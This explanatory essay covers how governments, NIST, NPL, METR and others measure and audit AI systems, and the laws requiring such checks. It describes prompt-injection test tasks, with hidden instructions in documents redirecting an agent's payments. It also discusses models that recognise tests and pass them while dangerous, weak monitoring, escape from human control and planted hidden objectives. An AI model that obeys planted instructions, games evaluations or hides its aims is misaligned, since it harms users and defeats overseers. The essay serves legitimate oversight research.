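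The government announced the National Physical Laboratory's (NPL) Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026, and NPL launched it on 10 November. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement service. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists three areas of work: the science of testing AI, help for companies that develop ways to check AI systems, and coordination among everyone involved. The centre is at an early stage. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) described a call for evidence, open until 9 October, to help NPL decide which testing problems to address first.

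NIST's consortium began with more than 280 organisations. The work of its new task groups will include writing what NIST calls "zero drafts", early versions of documentary standards that the agency hands to private standards bodies to finish. These could lead to an agreed procedure for testing an AI system, but they would not supply a measurement standard like the inspector's brass weight.

### How uncertain is a score of 70%?

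NIST's centre has published a list of the field's open questions. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman group them under three headings: whether a test measures what it is meant to, how to interpret the results, and how to measure AI systems in everyday use. They observe that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, and that some reports give scores without even basic error bars.

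Error bars are easy to calculate for a simple test. Suppose a laboratory asks a model 200 questions and it answers 70% correctly. If the questions are independent samples from a large pool of similar ones, the uncertainty at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

The score is therefore 70% ± 6.4 points. But test writers often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. If the questions come in groups of five, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. The uncertainty grows by the square root of 2.2, to ± 9.4 points. The 200 questions then give the laboratory about as much information as 91 independent ones.

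Suppose a second laboratory tests the same model and reports 80%. Metrologists would divide the ten-point difference by the combined uncertainty to get E, and accept that the laboratories agree if E is at most 1. Whether they agree by this test depends on what the laboratories did.

| What the laboratories did | Uncertainty of 70% score | Uncertainty of 80% score | Combined | E | Do they agree? |
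|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each drew its own 200 independent questions | ±6.4 | ±5.5 | 8.4 | 1.2 | No |
| Each drew its own 40 groups of five related questions | ±9.4 | ±8.2 | 12.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Both used the same 200 questions | ±3.8 | ±3.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 | No |

In the last row, neither laboratory can have drawn an easier set of questions, so only the model's inconsistency between runs should separate their scores. The ±3.8 assumes that the model always answers 110 of the questions correctly, always fails 30, and gets the other 60 right half the time. On that assumption, a gap of ten points would be too large to be due to chance, and the laboratories should look for a difference in their instructions, software or marking.

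NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, an AI system's performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its expected performance on the wider set of questions the test represents. A developer checking whether an update broke anything needs benchmark accuracy, while a hospital that wants to know how a system will handle its own questions needs something closer to generalized accuracy. The report also recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty along with each system's ability. These models can give more precise estimates from the same data, but only if their assumptions about how questions vary are roughly right.

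None of these calculations includes a fault that affects every question, such as answers that leaked into the model's training data.

### The network's tests of AI agents

The network has tried something like an interlaboratory comparison three times, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. A larger group tested models in several languages and on cybersecurity in February 2025. In July 2025 the network tested AI *agents*, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, such as reading files or sending email. The United States did not take part in that test, and the network has apparently published no joint test since.

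*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July test, which had two parts. One covered fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that mistakes could do no real harm. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, while others were ordinary requests with a trap. An agent might have to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password, or read a document with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Institutes in other countries translated the tasks, reviewed what the agents had done in their languages, and marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

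The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so it has an uncertainty of roughly 7 or 8 points from chance alone. Some of the variation between languages also came from translation. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find the person.

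One institute ran the main test for everyone and the others read the results, so this was not really an interlaboratory comparison. Annotators did not always agree. Some forced every attempt into pass or fail, while others more readily marked a hard case as not applicable. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marks for the English tasks, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, gives no figure for how far one institute's marks differed from another's.

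The other part of the test came closer to a real comparison. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia each ran two openly available models on hacking puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text on a practice computer. They used 40 hard puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. All three began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million *tokens* (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each then changed some settings to see which ones mattered.

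Most changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench. One of the models solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not others, so a laboratory that tried each puzzle once could easily have got a different score by repeating the test. Five attempts per puzzle removed most of that uncertainty, and ten were hardly better.

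The institutes also varied *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's summary reports the opposite. The longer report explains that F was less sensitive because two of its other settings already limited how random it could be, so the summary probably swapped the labels. A temperature of 0.7 therefore did not have quite the same effect on both models, just as the amount of wheat in a bushel depended on whether the seller had shaken the tub.

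National laboratories compare kilograms by different methods, but the three institutes aimed for a consistent set-up, including a version of Cybench that the American centre had written. Similar scores would mainly show that the software ran the same way in three places. Both models ran into bugs in the practice computers on 13% to 40% of the puzzles they failed, which UK AISI notes may have made the success rates too low. Institutes using the same faulty computers would all get scores that were too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

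A better design would give every institute the same saved copy of a model and the same description of what to measure, then let each write its own software. Their scores would probably differ more, which would show how much the choice of software matters. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Singapore and South Korea have since tested agents together again, on 12 routine office tasks such as setting up a new employee. The joint test was partly meant to share expertise, so it was not an independent check of one institute by the other.

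### Calibrating an AI grader

It takes people a long time to read what agents did, so testers often ask another AI model to mark the work. In the fraud and leakage test, two AI graders marked the same attempts as the human annotators and disagreed with them about 23% and 28% of the time on average. The AI graders were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the humans on the Mandarin tasks. Sometimes an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask the user a question. The humans marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it because the agent had not finished.

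A laboratory can calibrate a grader like this against people's marks. Suppose people mark 100 attempts and pass 40 of them. The AI grader passes 36 of those 40, and also passes 18 of the 60 that the people failed. It disagrees with the people on 22 attempts, and its pass rate is 54% instead of 40%. The laboratory now knows that the grader passes 90% of good attempts and 30% of bad ones, and can correct later results:

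corrected pass rate = (grader's pass rate − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30)

A reading of 54% becomes 40%, as it should.

The correction works only while the grader keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate. Suppose the next version of the agent is no safer but stops to ask questions more often, and as a result the grader now passes half of the bad attempts. The true pass rate is still 40%, but the grader passes 66% of attempts, and the old correction adjusts that to 60%. The laboratory would announce a 20-point improvement that had not happened. To avoid this, people have to mark a new sample for each new model, which reduces the saving.

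### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and issued its first full guidance at about the same time. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for independent testers who use existing benchmarks. It builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, and on points that members had agreed on in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists those points, including that testers should state their uncertainty, report enough detail for others to repeat the work, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

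A tester who follows the guidance works through roughly these steps:

1. Decide what the test is for, such as comparing two models or judging whether one could help criminals.
2. Define what the test should measure, and what it leaves out.
3. Look for benchmarks that measure it. Read some of the questions, and reject a benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered or whose answers they may have seen.
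4. Write down the whole procedure, mark every model by the same rules, and check automatic marking against people's judgement on a representative sample.
5. Adjust the instructions until the model does as well as it can, if the aim is to find its limits, and record every change.
6. Run the test, keep full records and look for errors in the software.

Step 5 makes comparison harder. The network wants identical marking for every model but allows testers to give different models different instructions, because instructions that suit one model may confuse another. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do at its best, but two competent laboratories may report different scores for the same model because one spent longer finding good instructions. Weights inspectors don't have this problem, because their effort doesn't change how heavy a shop weight is. Laboratories could at least report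 how much effort they put into finding instructions.

The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or *propensity* tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not explain how to interpret results. These omissions include most of what governments worry about, and the network acknowledges that they matter and may address them later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will pay particular attention to agents next. It also links to posts by three members on questions the network had left open. In one of them, Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or let a developer train on the questions.

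### Secret questions and studies of people

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. It will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST has, a return to the method NIST used for the speech contests of the 1980s. Keeping the questions secret protects scores from leaked answers, a problem that helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes, so they have to trust NIST. OpenAI found so many faulty problems in SWE-bench partly because the problems were public.

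NIST's centre has also begun work on measuring how much AI helps its users. In an *uplift study*, researchers give a task to people who have an AI system and to similar people who have only their usual tools, such as an internet search, and compare how well they do. On 24 November the centre published a draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February.

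Uplift studies come closer than benchmarks to the outcomes that matter, as the diabetes trial did for HbA1c, but they need many people. Suppose 30 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with AI help and 30 without, and 60% of the first group succeed against 40% of the second. The difference is 20 points, plus or minus about 25, so the AI may have made no difference. Reducing the uncertainty to 10 points would take about 185 people in each group. A model can answer 370 benchmark questions in minutes, while recruiting, training and supervising 370 people might take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

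### What AI behaviour has and lacks

The July 2025 joint test allows a direct comparison with physical units, because its two parts measured very different things.

| | Mass of a kilogram weight | Solving hacking puzzles | Handling private data safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measurand | Yes | Yes, the agent finds the hidden text or it doesn't | Only in part, since annotators disagreed about borderline cases |
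| Stable reference | The Planck constant | A saved copy of an open model, run with the same software | The same, but views of what is safe may also change |
| Calibration | Against a better weight | Hardly needed, because a program can check the answer | AI graders against people's marks |
| Comparison | Regular, with each laboratory using its own method | Three institutes with a shared set-up | One institute ran the main test and others marked it |
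| Custodian | BIPM, under a treaty | None | None |

The network could preserve an open model as a shared reference fairly cheaply, as Dale's laboratories did with the insulin powder. In the joint test, the institutes instead withheld the models' names and labeled them with letters. That was defensible, because they wanted to study methods rather than embarrass developers, but an outside laboratory cannot repeat the test without knowing which models to use.

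The lack of a custodian is a political problem. The network's members meet, publish and sometimes test together, but they have no treaty like the Metre Convention. Britain coordinates the network, but that does not make it the keeper of a reference model. Governments have also renamed or redirected several of these bodies within three years, but a unit is useful largely because it stays the same when ministers change. NIST and NPL have each kept physical standards for more than a century, which is a good reason to involve them. However, NPL's centre depends on a modest contract, and NIST's AI work has changed direction with the administration.

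### Measurement science or social science?

NIST, NPL and some researchers think metrology can do for AI much of what it did for other fields. Keller and colleagues see it as a source of rigorous methods for stating what was measured and how uncertain the result is. In *Getting the Measure of AI*, Hoffmann, who heads NPL's new centre, cites aviation and medicines as fields that measurement helped make safe. Hoffmann wants testers to measure real-world effects as well as models, and to keep checking systems after people start using them. Elija Perrier, who found little metrology in current AI testing, proposes a formal theory of AI measurement that would separate what testers observe directly, such as an answer, from what they infer, such as an ability to reason. Perrier hopes engineers could then use AI test results in the same risk calculations they apply to bridges and reactors, but concedes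 that what counts as a capability depends partly on how people choose to measure it.

Hanna Wallach and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) that AI testers share a problem with social scientists. People disagree about what reasoning, fairness and harm mean, just as they disagree about democracy and intelligence. The paper borrows a four-level scheme from political science. Researchers start with a *background concept*, the broad and disputed idea, then choose one explicit definition, build an instrument to measure it, and apply the instrument to get results. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to jump from the broad idea to the instrument. When people then object to a score, it is hard to tell whether they reject the definition or the way the test measures it.

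In the fraud and leakage test, the background concept was an agent that leaks private information, and the instrument was a set of tasks and a marking guide. Some tasks had no settled answer. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, which one annotator could reasonably call a leak and another could call appropriate medical care. More tasks or a better grader would not settle the question, because the annotators disagreed about what the word "leak" covered. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to treat such cases before the test begins.

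The test also counted more kinds of failure than its name suggests. On ordinary requests, an agent failed if it leaked data, refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. Agents failed about 30% of the harmless English tasks because they could not carry them out. An agent that leaked data could therefore get the same "safety" score as one that could not work the tools, although a customer would want to treat them very differently. Reporting leaks, refusals and breakdowns separately would fix much of this, and the institutes did record some of these distinctions.

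Wallach and colleagues also want better measurement, and their first steps are very similar to those in the network's guidance: define the concept, then justify the test. The two sides differ more over what a definition can achieve. Metrologists can define the metre by the speed of light and expect every country to accept it, because nobody gains much from a different metre. But a definition of fairness decides which complaints count, so some people are worse off under it however precisely a laboratory applies it.

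But physical measurement also had such disputes, and people settled them without waiting for a theory. The dispute over the heaped bushel was about what a buyer was entitled to, and Parliament ended the legal argument by abolishing the heap. Chemists chose one definition of HbA1c out of several that their machines had been measuring. In both cases somebody had the authority to choose, and the choice did not have to be the only correct one. Hacking puzzles need no such decision, so the institutes working on them could spend their time on temperature settings and token limits. A government could in principle define a leak of private data in law and have testers apply that definition. But the network's ten members have different privacy laws, so they might have to accept several definitions and report a separate score for each.

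## Who checks AI developers, and on what evidence, 2025 to 2026

The network's July 2026 guidance helps people who have already decided to run a test, but it doesn't oblige a developer to test its models or show anyone the results. Several laws now do, though most let the developer decide which results would be unacceptable.

### What the laws require

SB 53, the California law that uses the 10²⁶ compute threshold, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a *framework* explaining how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, but Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois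 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York details below come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Regime | What the developer must measure or disclose | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | A framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | Nobody routinely, but the law protects whistleblowers and the attorney general can sue | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
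| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Fine of up to $1 million, more for a repeat |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | State enforcement |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | Tests by current best methods, steps to reduce risk, and serious incidents | The European Commission, which can run its own tests | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or withdrawal of the model |
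| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | Access to a new model up to 30 days before release | The federal government | No formal penalty |

A company breaks SB 53 if it ignores its own framework, but it can write a lenient one, whereas grocers had to use the pound that Parliament defined. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

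The fines are also small. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

The EU relies more on documentary standards. For AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the details to European standards bodies. The law presumes that a developer who follows an officially recognised standard has complied. The Act also tells the Commission to encourage better measurement methods with help from metrology authorities. But the standards are late, and the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

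A code of practice published in July 2025 covers the most capable general models until standards exist. Signing is voluntary, but signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified one.

The American framework is officially voluntary. In the same month as the executive order that called for it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government can therefore make a developer withdraw a model without the public learning whether it failed a test, or which one.

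### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and reviews what developers write about their models' risks. It reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was published in October 2025 and concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low.

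Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covered February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written for security specialists.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

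Someone can accept a conclusion and still think the evidence for it is weak. A finding of "low risk" is informative only if the same methods would have produced a different result for a dangerous model. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a model is safe, and the methods rate 95% of safe models as low risk. If they also rate 95% of dangerous models as low risk, the finding should leave the reader 90% sure.

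| Share of dangerous models that the methods also rate as low risk | Reader's confidence after a "low" rating |
|---|---|
| 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 99% |

In the first case, the reader has learned almost nothing from 186 pages. METR's complaint is essentially that nobody knows which row applies. Evaluation awareness makes the first row more likely, because a dangerous model that recognises a test may pass it. METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable, so readers can't assume that its verdict on the July models applies to their successors.

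METR had split its verdict in the same way in May. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

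A small survey can easily miss a worrying answer that few people would give. If a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a colleague and all say no, as many as 14% of its researchers could still think yes, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 instead left the question blank but would have said yes, the limit rises to about 22%.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because, after the model's release, no one had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. An auditor who has to decide before release won't have that second kind of evidence.

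### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review and did neither. But METR had read the internal version of the risk report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came two weeks later and was more heavily redacted. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

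One difference between the public and private versions of the August report did become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the two. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

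Under OIML's rule for shop weights, 1.97 would count as below 2 only if the uncertainty were 0.03 or less, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Rounding to "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

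Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy. Details of how a company speeds up its research would help rivals as well as critics, and if they made every developer faster, publishing them could increase the risk that the assessment covered. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

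But secrecy also makes it harder to hold a developer to account. Financial auditors don't publish a client's ledgers either, but investors accept this because they know which accounting rules the client had to follow, and because an auditor who signs false accounts can lose the right to practise. Readers of METR's November verdict can't see most of the evidence and have no agreed rule for turning such evidence into a verdict, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. More readers would be most useful for ambiguous evidence like this.

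Redactions had mattered less in an earlier pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### The terms of METR's access

METR's position at Anthropic changed considerably during the autumn of 2026.

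| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |
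| Team working inside the company, from October | Almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto over the risk analysis |

The September work was unpaid, and METR (2026) says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, plus a few of METR's own tests. An evaluator working this way can notice inconsistencies but would struggle to find something the company has missed. The team working inside the company has six members, and Anthropic has given them desks and equipment, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

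Amodei had promised this access in September and compared it to the access of supervisors who work inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter article, rejects the comparison because a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

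The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger than the one about its social ties. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, so those ties have evidently not kept it from criticizing the company. But publishing criticism is the most it can do. If METR had judged the risk in October to be high, no law would have required Anthropic to change anything, whereas a weights inspector could seize a false weight and take the grocer to court.

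### Tests that come before standards

In most industries, people agree on a documentary standard and then test products against it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that in AI, evaluations "precede and, rhetorically, replace" agreed standards. In their account, people accept a standard because it is technical, subject experts write it, and a recognised body follows a consensus procedure that gives those affected a say. AI evaluations are also technical and produce numbers, so people readily talk about them as standards, even though their makers may not have followed such a procedure.

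Abdu and Jacobs think this gives companies authority they haven't earned. A company that publishes tests for child safety, bias and election misinformation starts to look like an expert in all three, although its staff may know mainly about AI. Because there are many competing benchmarks and no agreement on which to use, it can also choose the ones it does well on. And it can argue that regulation should wait because testing is immature. They cite Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, far behind that of aircraft and cars, and needed funding first.

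They seem too suspicious on that last point. Testing was immature, and people with no product to sell have reached the same view. Most of their evidence also concerns language, taken from company websites, policy papers and testimony. They don't show a regulator accepting a company's test in place of a standard. The state laws come closer to this than anything they quote, because the laws adopt each company's own definition of a dangerous result.

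Consensus documents are now appearing, and they answer part of the criticism:

- The international network's guidance on using benchmarks, and the NIST draft behind it, contain no pass mark.
- The first European standard for the AI Act to reach public comment, in October 2025, covers a developer's quality management. It is about procedures such as who approves a release and which records the company keeps.
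- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of 2023, also covers management. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025, which shows that an auditor had examined how the company runs its AI work, but tells a customer little about how a particular model behaves.

People who represent different interests are therefore reaching agreement on how to run tests and organise a company, but not on how much deception, or how much help with a weapon, is too much. Companies still set those limits in their frameworks, and Abdu and Jacobs's argument is strongest on this point.

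A test can be useful before there is an agreed standard. Airy ranked chronometers at Greenwich by a formula of his own, Toronto sold insulin by the rabbit unit before any international conference had met, and the HbA1c programme adopted a method that a clinical trial had happened to use. Airy and the diabetes researchers were not selling what they measured, but Eli Lilly was selling insulin. When it used a different unit from Toronto's, an outside committee made it change.

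A consensus procedure would not remove the companies' influence either. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that large firms have sometimes pushed for complicated standards to burden smaller rivals, and that since the 1980s groups of firms have written standards among themselves to avoid slower, wider consultation. AI developers belong to the consortium that advises NIST. Abdu and Jacobs want regulators to ensure that the public interest is represented in writing both the standards and the tests.

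### Separating evaluators from developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse between AI developers and auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against published minimum requirements, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would keep developers from shopping around for a lenient firm and auditors from depending on their clients for future contracts. The paper recommends private auditors under federal oversight because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of the agencies that might otherwise do the audits.

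Good evidence for assigning auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to have their pollution audited each year and chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that randomly placed some factories under a new system. The researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The study changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieved. It also depended on the second team being able to repeat a measurement at the same chimney, and nobody can yet repeat a measurement of an AI system's honesty with the same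 confidence.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic has since said it will rewrite that wording.

If the fee is opt-in, a company that expects a bad audit can stay out. If most of its rivals join, customers may take its absence as a bad sign, but only if they notice. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million and 0.01% of one earning $50 billion, so a fixed requirement would favour the largest developers unless the fee rose with revenue. Qualified evaluators may be harder to find than money. Sending six to each of the four companies in METR's pilot would take 24, and those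 companies compete to hire people with the same skills.

The speed of model releases is harder to deal with. METR's October review covered models from July, and by the time it came out, Anthropic had already published METR's evaluation of a newer model. A yearly audit of the kind Illinois will require would miss several releases. Auditors could instead examine how a company decides to release a model, as they do for quality management, and leave the testing of each model to others. This is cheaper and goes out of date more slowly, but a company can follow a sound procedure and still release a dangerous model if its tests are poor.

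In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make precise, standardised claims that an auditor could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that a model has learned to do well on those benchmarks. If regulators fixed today's methods in law, they might be stuck with them, as European regulators were for years with the old car test. Cotra wants developers to publish much more of the evidence, so that outside researchers can argue about it and work out better methods. This proposal conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment.

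The objection applies much less to factual checks. An auditor doesn't need a theory of misalignment to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported an incident on time or kept a safeguard switched on. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had left a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. The gap led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor with access to the company's systems might have found it sooner.

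Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that outside evaluators' new access produces useful results. One way is to test the evaluators, much as assessors test a calibration laboratory with an object whose value they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. An accrediting body could set similar exercises for auditors and repeat them as models change. A pass would show that an auditor can find the kind of fault people know how to plant, but a fault that arises by accident in training may be harder to find.
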